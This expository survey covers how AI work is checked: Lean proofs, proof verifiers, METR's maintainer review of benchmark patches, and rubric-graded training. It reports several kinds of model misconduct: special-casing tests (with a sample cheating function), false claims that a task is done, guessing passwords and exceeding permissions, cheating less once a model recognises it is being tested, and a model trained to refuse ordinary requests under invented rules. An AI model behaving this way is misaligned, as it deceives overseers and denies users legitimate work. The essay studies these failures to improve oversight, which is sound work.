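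A Lean proof may differ from the written proof beside it, though people often take it as evidence that the written proof is sound. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument for a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code and found that some of the intermediate results don't match. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, whereas the Lean version needs five. The theorem itself is correct, because Lean checked it, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's version of the lemma can't rely on the Lean proof to support it.

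*LeanSide* (2026) checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean, which makes it a decomposed overseer with a machine answering the sub-questions. The translation was less reliable on incorrect steps, which are the ones a student needs to hear about. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the translator had fixed a student's small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because Lean would not otherwise accept the code.

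### Proofs in ordinary language

Well over half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without any Lean code, and three of those have already been retracted because of a sign error. Answer keys don't help train a model to write such proofs. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025) avoids the need for a judge by starting from a known proof and training the model to produce reasoning that makes that proof more probable. This helps with training, but it can't show whether a new proof is right.

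The most detailed public attempt to train a judge of proofs is Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The team then trained a language model, the verifier, to read a proof, list any faults and predict the score. If the mathematician's score is *s* and the prediction is *s′*, the verifier earns

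$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A prediction of 0.5 for a worthless proof therefore earns half the reward.

This reward has a hole. Suppose a proof fails because of a mistake in its third step. A verifier that correctly scores it 0 but blames an imaginary mistake in the seventh step still gets full marks. Shao and colleagues closed the hole with a second judge, the meta-verifier, which asks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses and multiplied its rating, R_meta, into the verifier's reward:

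$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

R_format is 1 if the response has the right layout and 0 if not. The reward is a product of its terms, so a correct score with invented reasons now gets little reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. The meta-verifier rated these analyses, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the increase may overstate the improvement.

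The team next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main reward. When the model assessed its own work, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. So each response had to include a self-assessment, which counted for 24% of the reward, with the proof counting for 76%. If the model can't solve a problem and writes a proof that deserves 0, it can still earn up to 0.24 by assessing the proof accurately, but it earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

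As the proofs improved, the remaining errors became harder for people to find, and scoring by hand became too slow. The team replaced it with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier reviews that analysis several times, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives review, the proof gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

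This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

For the hardest competitions, the model kept 64 candidate proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these scores don't rely on the system's own verifier.

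The verifier is mostly a holistic judge, which reads the whole proof and gives it one score. Nobody supplies a list of sub-questions, or marks individual steps as the labellers of PRM800K did. Decomposition comes afterwards, when the meta-verifier examines the particular faults that the verifier reported. This is close to debate, and Shao and colleagues also rely on a version of debate's central assumption, because they found that reviewing a reported fault was easier than discovering one.

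In the labelling procedure, however, the meta-verifier checks only analyses that report faults. This protects against false alarms, but the only protection against a missed error is to run the verifier again. If every run overlooks the same gap, the proof gets full marks. Lean would not miss the gap, because it has to check every step. The results so far also come from competition problems, whose proofs are short enough for mathematicians to grade. A hundred-page research paper has many more places where every run could miss the same error.

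### Errors in answer keys and published proofs

An answer key can contain mistakes even when experts write it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers so that no judge would have to compare formulas. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in every case.

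Older tests contain many more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems. Of 98 recorded failures, 86 came from faulty questions or reference answers, four from grading errors, and only eight from the model's mistakes. In another set of 50 questions about condensed matter, 30 contained errors, and correcting them raised one model's average score from 61% to 87%.

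These are physics tests, but answer keys in mathematics work the same way. When models were weak, a mismatch with the key usually meant that the model was wrong. With a strong model, the key may be more likely to be wrong, and a program that only compares two numbers can't tell which one is. An expert has to compare the two solutions and find the line where they diverge. Irving and colleagues' debaters did the same thing when they narrowed a disputed count of primes down to a single number, so a decomposed overseer is still useful for this part of mathematics. Finding errors in the key also matters for training, since a wrong key rewards the wrong answer every time the question comes up.

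Published proofs have the same weakness, which machine checking has begun to expose. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how a company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and 43.1 million lines of code.

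Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups turned up a long list of errors. Most were minor, such as typing mistakes, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a major result on which the classification depends. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route. The classification is still true, and human readers were right to believe it. But during decades of expert review, each specialist had read only a part, and this left gaps that a checker found once it had to connect every part to the next. A missing hypothesis is easy to overlook because the paper that states a theorem and the paper that uses it may have different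 readers.

Human judgement is still needed to check the definitions behind a formal statement. According to Xena, the final Lean statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups, and as of November 2026 the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is good evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against one that would make it easier to prove.

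### When nobody understands the proof

Authors may be unable to explain their own proof even when it is correct and proves the right statement. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The organisers worried about the number of papers, their quality, and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

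STOC now allows authors to submit at most five papers, under their own names and in public. They must include a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears in person and explains the main ideas, how the proof works and what made it difficult. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but the organisers expect reviewers to use them to support their own judgement.

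The video tests the authors' understanding rather than the theorem, so a paper could pass every check in Lean and still fail. That makes sense for a conference that exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other. The instructions list topics to cover, but a reviewer has to judge from the whole talk whether the speaker understands the work.

Mathematicians also have to decide which theorems are worth proving. Chandra and colleagues note that a calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question concrete. In their experience, agents asked for new problems concentrated on details that a person would find uninteresting, and were poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard. They couldn't measure this, and other researchers may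 have had better results. But neither an answer key nor a proof checker can score the choice of question, so models have had far less direct training in it than in finding the answer.

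## What do passing tests leave unchecked in code?

Most software has only a test suite, which is a partial checker, unlike Lean's kernel. Suppose a company wants a function that gives the day of the week for any date, and tests it on three dates from 2024 and 2025. A function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year can pass all three tests and still give the wrong day for dates in January 1900. The tests also don't check whether another engineer could read the code, or whether it repeats a function the company already has. A decomposed overseer could check for each of these problems separately.

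### What maintainers rejected

The best evidence on what tests miss comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A program grades each solution by running tests the project's developers wrote.

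METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

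The tests rarely rejected valid patches. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. On this benchmark, a failed test is good evidence that something is wrong, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the patch is ready to use.

Maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Other patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, and some didn't solve it at all, so the gap is more than a difference in taste. The reasons for rejection also changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model's patch had only one fault, poor code quality.

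The gap greatly affects estimates of what a model can do. METR estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark covers too narrow a range of task lengths.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

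It's also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a very large margin of error. The blog Entropic Thoughts argued that a flat line fits the later acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. That conclusion goes too far, because a working patch with poor style is still better than one that doesn't work, even if maintainers reject both.

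The same post pointed out that nobody had measured newer models as carefully, and METR warns that its results might not apply to them. Repeating the study on the same *SWE-bench Verified* problems might not show whether they do, because Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

METR had found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Research Update*, in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

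Four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four got the main functionality wrong, three had missing or inadequate documentation, and none included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. Patches that failed the tests had problems with documentation and formatting about as often as patches that passed. Four patches are too few to establish much, but we would expect similar rates if the tests don't measure documentation or formatting.

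Both projects in the August study are large and mature, with stricter standards than many companies need. METR thought it somewhat unlikely that such standards will matter less when AI agents maintain the code, because documentation and readable code become more useful as a project grows.

### How training can reward a cheat

Tests can also reward code that doesn't attempt the task. Here is a function that passes the company's three weekday tests:

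```
def weekday(date):
    if date == "2024-02-29": return "Thursday"
    if date == "2025-01-01": return "Wednesday"
    if date == "2025-12-25": return "Thursday"
```

The code cannot work out a weekday, and it returns nothing for any date that isn't in the tests. Programmers call this special-casing the tests, and it is a form of reward hacking when a model does it to earn a reward.

Suppose a model in training writes eight solutions to this task. Two work properly and pass, one passes by special-casing the tests, and five fail. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Under GRPO, the advantages are

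$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-0.375}{0.484} \approx 1.29 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0-0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

All three passes get the same advantage, so training encourages the special-cased solution as strongly as the two real ones. If the five failures were honest attempts, cheating did better than trying honestly, with an advantage of 1.29 compared with an average of about −0.18 for the seven honest solutions.

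On a harder task, where the special-cased solution might be the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage would be about 2.65.

A reviewer could remove this incentive by checking whether each passing solution works out the answer or only recognises the test. If the special-cased solution then gets a reward of 0, the two real solutions each get an advantage of about 1.73, and the special-cased one gets −0.58, the same as the failures. Anyone who can read code could do this check for this function.

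Other cheats are harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to speed up a program to meet a difficult target. The clock ran only during one function, and the model did an unusual amount of work outside it. The model also tuned the code to the examples in the evaluation. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know what the clock measured as well as what the code did.

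### How often do models cheat?

Developers can measure cheating by giving a model an impossible task, whose tests no honest solution can pass. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from the developers' own reports in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and 29% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included a false claim that the task was complete.

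These percentages measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. A model that special-cases the tests and openly admits it would count only towards the first measure. A model that writes broken code without special-casing the tests, then reports success, would count only towards the second.

Instructions that discourage cheating help somewhat. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model), Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%.

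Some figures from later in 2026 are far lower, but they measure other behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model can stay within its permissions and still write code that special-cases a test.

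Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, during training, the model cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of attempts on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. In 0.18% of attempts on a set of tasks also given to the earlier models, the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done.

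The gap between 0.06% and 45% doesn't show that cheating has almost disappeared. The 0.06% covers ordinary training tasks, most of which presumably have honest solutions, and it counts only successful cheating. Attempts were much more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, Anthropic flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Anthropic counted attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and that definition doesn't seem to include special-casing tests the model can already see.

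*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report with independent evidence that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A benchmark that peralice helped build gives models tempting opportunities to cheat. Fable 5.2 took them about 10% of the time, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, took them about 30% of the time.

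However, some of this improvement may come from Fable 5.2 recognising that it is being tested. In one of the environments where it did cheat, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that a model that rarely cheats on a test may cheat more often on work it believes is real.

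### What automated reviewers catch

Developers can't pay people to read every training attempt, so Anthropic uses models to review them. Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the model being trained, reads a sample of attempts from every stage of training. It looks for cases where the model tried to get answers from outside the task, then judges whether this cheating was rewarded. A second reviewer compares the model's final report with its actions, and a third looks for the use of passwords or other credentials the model shouldn't have. Together, these reviewers form a small decomposed overseer that divides misconduct into narrow questions.

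These reviewers read the record of how the model worked, so they can catch cheating that no test of the finished code would reveal. For example, a solution copied from the internet may be excellent code. In the August 2025 study, METR excluded several attempts in which its agent had found the original developer's solution online, although they would have passed the tests.

Separate questions can also expose a false report. When Fable 5.2 took peralice's benchmark, an automated grader marked some attempts as cheating. The model's explanations seemed honest, so peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader, but the grader was right. The model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. A reviewer who judged the explanation as a whole could easily miss this, but comparing each number with the code would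 reveal it.

Automated review works less well when it's hard to say what counts as cheating. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. A few of these tasks opened with a login page but supplied no password, and training rewarded attempts that guessed common passwords or created new access keys. Anthropic's staff found the problem by reading attempts. They report that automated reviewers often can't tell whether an action in such a complicated setting is a hack, because there are so many ways to complete a task.

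The published rates also don't show how much the reviewers miss. Anthropic designed the reviewers that look for false reports and misused credentials to flag only clear-cut cases, which makes each flag more trustworthy but means the true rates may be higher.

### One verdict or several?

METR's two studies used different kinds of review. In August 2025, its researchers gave each patch a yes or no on five criteria: core functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and other aspects of code quality. They counted a patch as mergeable only if it passed all five. In March 2026, the maintainers judged each patch as a whole, deciding whether to accept it and giving their main reason if they didn't.

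Neither study shows which kind of review is more accurate. The two studies used different patches, models and reviewers, and METR didn't have anyone judge the same patches both ways.

The March results show that a single verdict becomes unreliable when a patch is nearly ready to merge. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches, although the projects had already accepted all of them. Yet they rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. METR takes this as a sign that personal judgement plays a part in the last stage of acceptance. The hard part was deciding whether the remaining flaws were serious enough to send a patch back.

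Splitting the review into criteria would identify those flaws, but somebody would still have to decide how much each one matters. Rejecting a patch for any reported fault avoids that decision, but it can reject many good patches. If a reviewer wrongly reports a fault 5% of the time on each of five criteria, and the mistakes are independent, this rule will reject about 23% of perfect patches.

Specific criteria are more clearly useful when the author can revise. An agent can't do much with a bare rejection, but it can act on a comment that the documentation is missing. METR thought many of the individual faults in its August study would be easy to fix in this way. The agents in the March study never got such comments, so we don't know how much of the 24-point gap one round of comments would close.

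### Would better tests be enough?

Developers could close part of the gap by writing more tests, without a decomposed overseer. Programs can already check formatting, and a wider set of tests can catch many changes that break other code. The maintainers in the March study worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run, which might have caught some of the faults they found. Hiding the tests from the model also makes special-casing much harder. METR did this in August 2025 and found no special-casing in the patches it reviewed.

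Clearer instructions can help too. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on chess instead of code. Although the instructions said the test was of the model's own ability, Astra used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the program in any of the next five games. Some apparent cheating may be a reasonable reading of vague instructions. However, five games is a small sample, and Astra's failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse.

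Tests can't replace every judgement. METR gives documentation as an example of something that is difficult to test automatically, because it is prose without a fixed structure. A program can confirm that a function has a description, but it can't easily check whether the description would help a new colleague. A test suite is also a kind of decomposition, in which people choose the sub-questions and a program answers them, so no sub-question covers a bug that nobody anticipated.

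Stronger models also find gaps that earlier ones missed. When Anthropic audited the computer tasks it had used to train Mythos 5.1, around half of them either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic had checked for such gaps beforehand, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find some of them. It has temporarily withdrawn the faulty tasks. Anthropic later wrote, in an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance.

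The audit also suggested a way for weaker overseers to keep up with stronger models. Anthropic found that weaker models, given much more computing time and suitable tools and instructions, could discover more of the hacks that stronger models would later use. In code, a decomposed overseer may therefore be most useful for examining the tests, asking what each one measures and how a solution could pass it without solving the problem. A company that gets several hundred fixes a day can't have a person carefully review each one, but closing a gap in the tests once protects every later fix that relies on them.

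## Has decomposition returned as the grader for tasks without a checker?

Developers can't use a test suite to check whether medical advice is sound or a short story is good. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks, many now write a rubric and have a language model score each response against it, item by item. The rest of the training works as it does in mathematics. So decomposition has returned as a grader. It helps most when the judge is weak, but a model in training can learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the task well.

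### From an answer key to a list of criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that rubrics began as a way to evaluate finished outputs and only later became a source of rewards. It distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgement, analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Atomic rubrics are the closest to the question trees of 2018.

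Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give him in the first four hours. The rubric has seven items. Two are essential: using the right formula and recommending a safe first dose. Three more are important, one is optional, and one covers a pitfall, which is failing to mention the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

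$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *cⱼ* is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is the weight of that criterion. An answer key is the special case with a single criterion.

In training, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the weights in this example add up to 5.3. An answer that does everything except recommend the safe dose, the one thing the doctor asked for, still earns a high reward of 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a second version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, decides how to combine the criteria and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

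Rubrics can also grade responses that pass simpler checks. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a 124-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Ant Group to build interactive web applications. A response scored 0 if its format or code was invalid, 0.1 if the application couldn't run, and otherwise between 0.2 and 1, depending on which required functions worked. The model's pass rate on a benchmark of such applications rose by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%.

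### Does scoring item by item beat one verdict?

*Soft-SVeRL*, which tests a method called Soft-RLVR, has the most controlled comparison. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow detailed instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A program can check instructions like these, but the study used one only to measure the results, not to train the model. For training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. A separate judge model answered the questions one at a time, and the reward was the share of yes answers. In the other version, the same judge gave one yes or no for the whole response.

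The model followed 73.9% of the test instructions before this training. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, item-by-item scoring raised that to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for the single verdict. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict did slightly better, 85.6% to 85.0%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklist questions, so the comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of item-by-item scoring.

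The smaller judge was much better at judging one instruction at a time than whole responses. It recognised 87% of the individual instructions that a response had followed, but approved only 48% of the responses that followed all their instructions. It was only slightly better at catching failures, at 72% for single instructions and 66% for whole responses.

Gunjal and colleagues worked on medicine and science tasks that no program could mark. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best rubric method achieved relative gains over a plain 1-to-10 rating of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them, so the GPQA-Diamond gain is probably the fairer guide.

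In the best method, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single rating. This result supports giving a judge explicit criteria, but it doesn't support adding up separate verdicts.

Some of the gain came from extra information, because stronger models had written the rubrics with a reference answer in front of them. Gunjal and colleagues separated the two effects on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

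| What the judge had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a good reference answer. In a related test with slightly more training prompts, even rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter model brought the score to 31.9%, so the benefit doesn't depend on using a much stronger model to write the rubrics.

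*ARES* (2026) reports a smaller difference. Rubrics written for each prompt gave an average score of 52.7 over seven benchmarks, one general rubric gave 51.8, and a single overall score from a judge gave 49.5.

### How much noise does averaging remove?

A weak judge gains more from a checklist because averaging cancels some of its mistakes. Suppose a response meets all ten criteria in its rubric, and the judge is right 80% of the time. A single verdict is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40. For the average of *K* such verdicts, the standard deviation is

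$$0.40\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the ten errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation falls to 0.13. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to about 0.30.

The difference matters because training compares responses. A response that meets five of the ten criteria would score 0.50 on average, and a perfect response would score 0.80. The 0.30 gap is more than twice the noise when the errors are independent, but only as large as the noise when they are correlated. Adding criteria barely helps in the correlated case, where even a thousand would leave a standard deviation of 0.28.

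Errors are likely to be correlated, since one model usually answers all the questions about a response. If fluent writing biases its judgments, it may wrongly approve several criteria at once. *Soft-SVeRL* proves that averaging reduces noise in proportion to the number of items, but the proof assumes independent errors, which the paper calls an idealised assumption. A similar problem arises when several pieces of safety evidence share an assumption.

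The calculation also suggests why the checklist stopped helping the larger judge. If a single verdict is right 95% of the time, its standard deviation is 0.22, so averaging removes less noise. But averaging still gives two thirds of the reward to a response that follows two of three instructions, even if the user needed all three.

### What happens to a criterion the rubric omits?

Averaging removes random errors in the judge's answers, but it can't make up for a question missing from the rubric. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever, and the rubric has no item for stating clearly when to see a doctor. A response with this advice in its first line and one with it on the third page then get the same expected score. More judges, better judges or more verdicts on the existing items won't separate them. If the longer response also earns a few extra points for mentioning more things,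 training will favour it. Leike and colleagues warned of this problem in 2018.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports almost exactly this case in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with summed item scores. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

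A language model did the scoring on both measures, so this isn't a clinical finding. But two judges from different model families, given no rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

To see what raised or lowered the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and scored them again. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis, added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score, because no criterion forbade it. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

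The needless test reflects a missing criterion, but the deleted advice is a problem of aggregation, since adding up scores lets a model offset one serious failure with several easy successes. Changing how the criteria were scored, without rewording them, fixed part of this. The model recovered nearly 40% of its loss on the physicians' criteria when the judge scored the whole list at once, and about a third when the model had to meet every criterion in a group to get credit for any of them. The researchers' full method also gives each group a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left out much of what the rubrics asked for.

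The damage did not extend to creative writing, where both judges preferred the model trained on summed scores in nearly every pair. This may be because a story has fewer points on which everything depends.

### The case for judging the whole response

A holistic judge isn't tied to a checklist, so it can object to a buried referral even if nobody thought to ask about it. Results so far give some support for this approach. The larger judge in *Soft-SVeRL* did as well with one verdict as with a checklist, and Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a single rating. Many newer judges are also reasoning models, which write out an analysis before scoring and may break the problem into parts themselves.

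Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring guide training better than judges that score immediately. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a strong model, as the gold standard and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges of both kinds, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce about 164,000 of these scores. Each smaller judge supplied the rewards for training another model, and the gold-standard judge scored that model's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

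Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up reward hacking. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge kept falling. A larger judge only delayed this. When the models were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold-standard scores kept rising too, which looked like a clear success.

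When the researchers read the outputs, they found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers added warnings to its instructions. The responses would be useless to anyone who wanted a story, but on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat the reference system 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

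One of the prompts asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing. A person who asked only "Is there an essay?" would have rejected the response at once. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason. Before any fine-tuning, the rubrics raised its agreement with the gold standard from 42 to 61 on a scale where 100 is perfect. After fine-tuning, they raised it from 88 to 90. Models trained with this judge still learned to hack it. However, the judge used the rubric to produce one overall score, so the experiment didn't test whether answering each question separately would have made the judge harder to hack.

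It does show that a judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of responses poorly predicts how the judge will perform in training. After fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning had almost the same agreement, but training with them produced very different models.

### Checking one likely fault

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of exhaustive checking, which looks up every claim in a text, and holistic judging, which gives an overall impression. In a short biography with almost thirty factual claims, a second model, the critic, names one claim that is probably wrong, and a validator looks up only that claim in Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is wrong, the writer gets 1 if it's right, and the other model gets 0.

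One check can be enough because of a simple identity. Let *R(a, c)* be 1 if answer *a* meets criterion *c* and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\prod_{c} R(a,c) = \min_{c} R(a,c)$$

An answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it does worst on. A perfect critic would always find that criterion, so the other checks would add nothing. This also removes the trade-off that harmed the medical model, because the writer gets no reward if a single fault is confirmed, however many easy criteria the answer meets.

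RLAC raised the share of correct claims in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7%, and training with a learned reward model reached 72.3%. RLAC's main benefit over exhaustive checking is that it needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000, since the gain in accuracy was small and the exhaustive method produced slightly more correct claims per biography. In programming, where nobody can list every possible test, RLAC averaged 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on a fixed set of tests, while using only 9% of the problems.

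The method depends on both the validator and the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's answers with random ones, a smaller model ended up less accurate than it had been before training. When they stopped training the critic, the writer adapted to the critic's habits and learned to avoid being caught by saying less. The share of correct claims was still high, at 82.5%, but the biographies contained only 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept training.

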